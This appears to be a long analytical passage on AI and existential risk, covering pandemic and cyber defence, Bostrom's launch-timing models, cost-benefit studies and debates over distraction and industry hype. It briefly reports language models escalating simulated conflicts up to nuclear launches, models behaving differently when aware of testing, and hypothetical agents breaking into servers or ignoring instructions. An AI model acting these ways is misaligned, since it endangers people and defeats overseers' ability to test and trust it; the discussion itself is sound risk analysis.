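AI has given people some new defences, but nobody has shown that it has reduced the existential risk from any other source. It has also helped to create the problem in each of the main areas.

AI can give early warning of a pandemic, but the warning is useful only if governments act on it, and AI can't yet make them do so. On 31 December 2019, the Canadian company BlueDot, which used AI to scan news and health reports, warned its clients about an outbreak of pneumonia in Wuhan, but Covid-19 still spread around the world.

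Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has ordered something dangerous. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxins and other harmful proteins so that the software often missed them. The researchers and the companies developed a fix, and the updated software caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work. AI had created the weakness, but the defenders closed most of it because they found it first. The fix doesn't help if a customer uses a supplier that never checks orders.

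Engineered pandemics account for more of Ord's estimate of total existential risk than any other known danger except AI, so protection against them would matter most. AI might help to design vaccines quickly, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute them, and an attacker would not face those delays. The tests in which AI outscored expert virologists show that the same knowledge is available to attackers and defenders.

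**Cyberattacks.** Defenders have better evidence of progress here. In August 2025, AI systems in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software. They repaired 43. Automatic repair is an advance because overworked programmers often take months to fix flaws. Defenders also gained when Anthropic and OpenAI discovered the weaknesses in internet cryptography early.

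Still, attackers can exploit any flaw that AI finds until everyone has installed the fix, and hospitals and water companies tend to be slow to install fixes. Better cyber defence would also do little to reduce existential risk directly, because a cyberattack is unlikely to end civilisation unless it sets off something worse.

AI could in principle reduce the risk of nuclear war by helping to detect false alarms or check that countries are keeping to arms treaties, but the public evidence is mostly about its dangers. In January 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an experiment in which five language models played the leaders of imaginary countries. All five sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, and no government is known to have let a language model make such a decision.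 In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was sensible, but it limits a danger from AI and doesn't show that AI makes war less likely.

Bostrom is hopeful about superintelligence, but he thinks the world might become more dangerous shortly before it arrives. If the world's death rate changes sharply when AI is close to human level, he thinks it is more likely to rise than to fall, because new weapons and political instability could arrive quickly, while new medicines need long trials. He concludes that once AI is close to human level, people shouldn't wait long before moving on to superintelligence. Someone who doubts that the next generation of AI would be safe could draw the opposite conclusion and try to stop development before AI gets close to human level.

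The order in which dangers and defences arrive therefore matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that AI may disrupt public debate before it can help repair the damage. A small group might also use moderately advanced AI to seize a country. A later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance of power, because that group would control it. People may be able to postpone other problems until AI can help. For example, countries could agree not to send settlers or machines beyond the solar system until they have had time to decide, with AI's advice, how to govern what happens there.

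### Bostrom's case for accepting a large risk

Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive now. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine improves enormously. He therefore rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player risks death for nothing.

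His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live without it. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If that chance never rose, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

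Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that the chance of success, 1 − x, must exceed about 2.9%. The launch therefore raises life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%.

This result depends on superintelligence ending ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest worthwhile risk would be 33%. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting to the model. While people wait, safety research reduces the danger, but about 2.5% of them die each year, given an average of 40 remaining years.

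Suppose the initial risk is 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth every year. Waiting a year cuts the risk to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But the 2.5% of people who die during that year lose their 80% chance of a very long life, which also costs about two points. The gain and the cost nearly cancel out, and the best delay is only about eight months. These are the best delays under other assumptions:

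| Yearly reduction in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

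Moderate safety progress favours the longest delays before launch. Waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, which favours launching early, while very fast progress soon reduces the danger, so only a short wait is favoured.

More realistic assumptions change the best time to launch superintelligence. If people value each year of life 3% less than the one before it, distant centuries matter less and they should be more careful. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, they should then never launch, whereas under the simpler model they should launch at once. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, they should launch sooner. Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once people have a finished system to study. He therefore tends to favour developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, which he summarizes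 as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

None of this is an estimate of net existential risk. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he planned to work out the best timing for reducing existential risk but set it aside because the paper was already too long. His models count only the lives of existing people, so if everyone died tomorrow, they would count the years those people lost but not the end of humanity as a further loss.

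That choice matters a great deal, because an individual is much more likely to die in a given year than humanity is. If we keep the 20% initial risk and the 10% yearly improvement but aim to maximize humanity's chance of long-term survival, the background risk implied by Ord's figures replaces the death rate. If AI would halve that risk, the best delay rises from eight months to about 38 years. Even if the yearly background risk were ten times as high, the best delay would be about 16 years. These delays are too long if safety research runs into diminishing returns or if a pause of that length is itself dangerous. But they show that an argument for haste based on people's own life expectancy can't be reused as an argument about existential risk.

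### The critics and Bostrom's answers

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, made one of the main objections in the online discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that besides long and pleasant lives, people alive today want their children to be happy, the world to continue and the world they live in to be one they understand. Bostrom accepted this but replied that he was examining one part of a complicated moral question and would not endorse the paper's standpoint on its own. The paper does cover concern for relatives, which he thinks roughly cancels out, since people who want more time for their children may also want a quick cure for their parents.

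That answers only part of the objection. Concern for living relatives may cancel out, but the wish for humanity to continue does not, because hardly anyone wants it to end. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's model to see how much this matters. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, launching after eight months gives people a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations, they would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6%. A modest concern for the future is therefore enough to overturn the case for a quick launch, at least in the simpler model.

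Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, thought this standpoint was a bad basis for public decisions. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments already behave more as if they care about current citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. Bostrom is probably right about that, but Habryka replied convincingly that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

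Another reader asked about a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would roughly break even. Most people would find that monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only what happens to average life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to judge deliberately killing people differently from allowing a risky technology. This is a fair defence of the model, although he titled his table of such limits "Acceptable AI-risk". Quoting the 97% as the amount of risk that people ought to accept would misrepresent the model.

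Some readers thought the models left out important possibilities. One pointed out that AI might leave people alive in permanent servitude to whoever controlled it, which could be worse than death. Another replied that the powerful would have no economic reason to enslave people if machines did all the work better, though they might still be cruel. Others complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. He agrees that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer wait, and he told one critic that his approach would favour much slower development if people were safe both individually and collectively. Funding research into ageing would therefore weaken the case for haste, even by his own reasoning.

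In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the likely influence of Bostrom's paper. He accuses Bostrom of preparing an excuse for its reckless conclusions, namely that he was only exploring one point of view. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, particularly when the postponed half of the analysis is about human extinction. Bostrom does say that the paper by itself does not support any particular policy. But the complaint has some basis, because he also calls surgery the "appropriate" comparison for superintelligence without adding that this holds only from one point of view.

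Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He offers no survey of what people would accept, and some would surely take the gamble, especially if they were old or ill. Bostrom had told Kulveit that researchers can work out the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. They can, but a surgeon still needs the patient's permission to operate, and a company that launched a superintelligence would risk the lives of billions of people who had never agreed to it.

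## How should a chance of extinction be weighed against smaller, surer harms?

A government that can fund one more AI programme might have to choose between catching fraudsters who clone voices and preventing a takeover by superintelligence. The simplest way to choose is to compare expected harm. Suppose AI is certain to cause 100,000 deaths over the next decade. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so a 0.0012% chance of extinction in the same decade would have about the same expected death toll.

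Even the fairly sceptical superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.4% chance of causing extinction by 2100, or about 0.05% a decade if the risk is steady. That is about 40 times the break-even figure. By this measure, extinction deserves far more attention than harms that are already happening, but the measure leaves out a great deal.

### What expected harm leaves out

The good that the next dollar would do depends on how much it reduces a risk, which can't be inferred from the size of the risk. Suppose the chance of extinction this decade is 1%. One programme would prevent half of the 100,000 certain deaths, saving 50,000 lives. Another, at the same cost, would lower the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.999%, saving 83,000 lives in expectation. If it lowered the chance only to 0.9999%, it would save 8,300. The choice depends on whether the second programme removes a thousandth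 of the risk or a ten-thousandth, and nobody can measure the difference.

Weak evidence doesn't automatically make a risk less important. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should treat it as about 1%, and almost all of that average comes from the higher figure. But weak evidence makes prevention harder to manage. Officials can count fraud victims before and after a new law, whereas a programme against extinction could fail for years without anyone noticing.

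Who bears the harm also matters. Extinction would affect everyone, but present harms often fall on people who had no say and gained nothing, such as children whose classmates turn their photographs into sexual images. Those classmates are wronging them, and a larger danger elsewhere doesn't remove the duty to stop it. Police still investigate assaults even if pandemic prevention would save more lives for the same money.

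Society can recover from a contained harm and correct the mistakes that led to it, but it cannot do so after extinction. This is a reason to start work on preventing extinction before the evidence is conclusive.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

Longtermists are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. Many argue that far more people could live in the future than are alive now, that their lives would probably be good, and that a world with more good lives is better. If so, the worst thing about extinction is that it would prevent all those lives.

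If humanity lasted another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and each living 80 years, 100 trillion more people would be born. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 100,000 lives in expectation, as many as preventing all the certain deaths would.

Many people reject the last premise, because a couple who decide not to have children do not harm the children they might have had. Others think extinction would be uniquely bad for a different reason, such as a duty to earlier generations not to throw away what they built. That view gives extinction extra weight without adding up trillions of possible lives.

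Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object on more practical grounds that the longtermist argument would justify too much. If the loss of future generations matters overwhelmingly, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk. They might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, or pay researchers large salaries to avoid any slightly risky technology, and they would have to cut pensions, medical care and parks to fund it. Voters would throw out a government that tried this, so a democracy can't base its policy on the argument.

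### The case from people alive today

Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They use the cost-benefit test that US agencies apply to road safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, an amount economists call the value of a statistical life.

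Their calculation covers AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They propose measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and judge that these measures would lower the chance of a disaster killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a disaster would kill at least five in nine people, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit comes later than the cost, they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

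The figure of 0.1 points is a judgement. Most of the money would go on defences against pandemics and only about $10 billion on AI safety and governance, so the total could pass the test even if the AI spending were useless. But by the same method, the AI spending would need to lower the chance of such a disaster by only about one in 65,000 to be well spent.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP.

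That is the value of removing the whole risk, so Jones also has to allow for how well the spending works. If s is the best share of income to spend, then

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries cautious numbers: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption. Their product is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP to reduce the risk.

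The full model has a single 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. People in the model care only about their own lives. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

| Assumptions | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) | Risk that remains |
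|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| People also care modestly about future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations that drew the uncertain values at random, with an initial risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In the other third it was zero, mostly when the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

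The increase from 1.8% to 15.8% comes mainly from a more optimistic assumption about how effective spending is. In the main case, raising spending by 1% cuts the risk by about 0.28%, which is 27 times the cautious figure. Nobody has measured the true effect. One per cent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, and there may not be enough capable researchers to use that much money well.

How much to spend also depends on the probability of extinction. By a rough calculation with Jones's other main values, spending nothing is best if the risk is below about 0.24% over the decade. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.4% by 2100, spread evenly, comes to much less than that per decade. The tournament experts' estimate of 3% comes to about 0.4% a decade, which would justify spending 5% or 6% of GDP a year. People who disagree about the probability therefore can't settle their argument with Jones's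 model, but it does show that those who are worried can argue for spending without appealing to future generations.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that a government acting in everyone's interest would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if it accepted Yann LeCun's very low estimates. But this figure assumes that the spending would remove the risk completely, which no known programme can do. Their observation that the world spends close to 0% of its income on AI safety is more useful, because it suggests that good, cheap projects may still lack funding.

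### When the probability is tiny or unsupported

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, compares the case for prioritizing extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. If a harm is infinite, multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity. An outcome that was bad enough would then always take priority, however unlikely it was.

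Nobody can tell whether a given research project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion or raises it by the same amount, for instance by helping a careless company build better AI. This is a strong objection to acting on such a small reduction in risk, because when extinction is at stake, an error too small to detect could reverse the decision.

The objection is much weaker against Shulman and Thornley or Jones, who put a finite value on each life and consider risks of around 1%. People routinely insure against risks of that size. Richards and colleagues point out that society spends little on deflecting asteroids, but Ord puts the risk from all natural disasters combined at a thousandth of the risk from AI, so spending much less on asteroids is consistent with taking AI seriously. Richards and colleagues also suspect that AI researchers don't really believe in the danger, because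 most of them keep working and oppose nuclear-style controls. But some may keep working because they expect less careful rivals to continue if they stop.

The philosopher Huw Price thinks critics put the burden of proof on the wrong side. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues from ordinary risk management that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Thorstad replies, in effect, that a claim as strong as the permanent defeat of humanity needs a correspondingly strong argument. The two positions can be reconciled, because a small chance of disaster can justify research and precautions, while a claim that disaster is likely, or a demand for large sacrifices, needs better evidence.

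### Should observable harms come first?

Richards and colleagues want governments to start with harms that researchers have documented, such as surveillance and biased decisions. The further ahead people plan in a fast-moving field, the less they know, so a plan for superintelligence may turn out to be useless. The group objects to ranking the risk of extinction from AI with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, but doesn't want research on it to stop.

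In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) turns this preference into a hierarchy. The first level contains "observable" risks, including job losses, bias and the concentration of power. The second, "speculative" level contains misaligned superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, because nobody had observed either by November 2025.

The hierarchy gives priority to harms backed by good evidence, but it has two problems. First, the line between observable and speculative harms is hard to draw. El Louadi treats job losses as observable, but the evidence offered is a forecast that over 300 million jobs are "at risk". Second, evidence can change faster than policy. A year later, METR concluded that AI had substantially sped up research at Anthropic. That isn't the runaway process El Louadi had in mind, but a government that waits until a danger is fully observable may have little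 time left to respond. Few people would call preventing a full-scale nuclear war a speculative concern, even though no country has fought one.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. It assumed that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether this is true of ordinary people.

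They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

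Headlines about extinction made people more worried about it. They raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points.

The one exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and the larger third experiment found no such effect.

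In every group in the experiments, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harms include human extinction. Perhaps they gave anything very bad a rating near the top of the scale. The experiments took place two years before the attack on Hugging Face, so the public's views may have changed.

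This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about deepfakes or discrimination, but weak evidence of what years of such coverage would do. Survey respondents can also rate every danger as serious, while a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose which danger to address.

### Money and lawmakers' time

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, makes the same distinction. It finds that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against individuals being distracted, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which are the main concerns of Richards and colleagues. Parliaments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can't study everything, and people tend to focus on what others focus on.

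Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. On their reconstruction, the argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms because it attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

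They find little support for any of this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives already had power, and those in industries such as tobacco used it to play down dangers. Companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them, as Google did in 2024 when it took Gemini's image generator offline for producing historically inaccurate pictures of people. That year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the bill aimed at catastrophic risks.

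These examples show that existential risk hasn't crowded out everything else, but not how much more lawmakers would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. California's legislature spent months on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and some of that time might have gone to another law. One of the paper's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased or abusive material from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

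The claim that talk of extinction diverts resources from work on present harms is plausible but unproven. To settle it, researchers would have to track budgets, staff and legislative time over several years and compare places where existential risk became prominent with places where it didn't.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Critics also accuse AI companies of using talk of extinction to sell their products. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity sounds like one that deserves a huge share of society's money. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes a similar point. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* recalls that in 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, which made people more curious about the company's work, and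 then released it without any disaster.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang made the most prominent version of this accusation in September 2026. He said there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030, and that people who claimed otherwise must have "ulterior reasons". Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports Huang's theory that AI companies want to escape the laws that already apply to them. A company might accept new safety rules in return for protection from lawsuits. But Hong also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed independent evaluators and common safety standards, which would add to the company's obligations. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem* reports that Huang had raised a different worry in January, that companies lobby for strict rules that suit themselves. This worry is more plausible, since a large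 company can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small rival.

Huang has a stake too. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings* notes that demand for AI chips has raised Nvidia's value to $5.3 trillion, and a slowdown would hurt its sales. Huang replied that Nvidia's success depends on safe products. Anthropic could say the same, so his reply doesn't help us decide whom to believe.

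According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its planned public share sale that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". About 80 of the 261 pages in the prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, covered risks, and 48 covered the business. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks.

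Companies list risks in a prospectus partly because investors can sue over dangers that a company knew about and hid. Anthropic later made a longer version of its prospectus public, and CBS News' report on it, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, quotes an expert on share offerings who says that sprawling lists of risks are common. The legal motive makes Anthropic's warning about extinction poor evidence both of hype and of how likely the company thinks extinction is.

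It is unclear whether such warnings help a company raise money. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, found that the prospect of an apocalypse was "surprisingly bullish". Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the warnings were "a massive failure" as marketing because they led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as the companies needed to grow, though it adds that individual whistleblowers can gain podcast appearances and book deals. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety tests, and that Sam Altman signalled that the company would not go ahead with its own share sale amid growing safety risks. Like its limits on Astra, OpenAI's willingness to give up revenue makes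 its warnings more credible.

Other behaviour is less reassuring, and a company can profit from voicing fears about its product even if they are sincere. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* reports that in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks, arguing that less careful rivals would take over. The prospectus gave no figure for safety spending, though Anthropic had said separately that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July.

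A warning can be true even if the people giving it stand to gain from it. Turing and Good described the danger long before there were AI companies to invest in, and academics with no AI company to promote have repeated it since. The companies' interests are a good reason to ask for outside evidence, both when the companies warn of danger and when they promise safety.

### What helps with both, and what doesn't

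Some measures would reduce both present harms and existential risk, so people can support them without agreeing on the odds of extinction. An incident reporting system, for example, could require companies to report both a chatbot that encouraged self-harm and an agent that broke into another company's servers. It would have to cover minor failures as well as disasters, because a minor case of an agent ignoring its instructions may be an early sign of something worse.

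Independent testing before release can check whether an AI system discriminates and whether it would help with biological weapons, but it is likely to work better for present harms. There is no reason to expect a hiring program to treat applicants more fairly during an audit, whereas Anthropic admits in its prospectus that models' awareness of being tested significantly limits the company's ability to judge their safety.

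Liability, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause, has a similar limit. Huang wants courts to apply existing liability law before governments write new rules. This could help victims of fraud or dangerous advice, and it would give companies a reason to control their agents. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is no stronger for a disaster that kills a billion people than for one that bankrupts the company. After an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Governments would need to require insurance or set safety rules in advance to cover the worst cases.

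Research can also help with both present harms and extinction risk. Brookings, which ranked present harms first, still supported work on everyday misalignment because it might help with controlling more capable systems. Richards and colleagues favour research on detecting manipulation by AI, and think everyone can agree that autonomous AI should be kept out of the nuclear chain of command.

Pausing development of the most advanced models would create a conflict between reducing the risk of extinction and helping people alive now. A pause could give safety researchers time, but it would do little about voice cloning or biased hiring, because the systems responsible are already in use. It could also delay medicines and other benefits. Shulman and Thornley count such delays among the burdens that very cautious policies place on people today, and the delays have a large effect in Bostrom's 2026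 model. Policy design cannot remove the disagreement between someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, and may think a year's delay is worthwhile, and someone who puts it at 0.01% and will think mainly of the patients who could have lived.

People divide differently over the open release of models, which lets anyone download and modify them. Richards and colleagues warn that restrictions meant to prevent a rogue AI could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Outside researchers can examine an open model for bias, and small companies can build on it without depending on a large one. But users can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it if someone discovers that it can help make a pathogen.

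Whether a mistake can be corrected offers some guidance. A developer that waits six months for outside tests can still release the model afterwards, but one that releases it too early can't take it back. This favours delaying models that are close to a dangerous level of ability and releasing weaker ones openly. But the restrictions need an expiry date or regular review, because they could help a few companies gain control of the technology, which could also be very hard to reverse.
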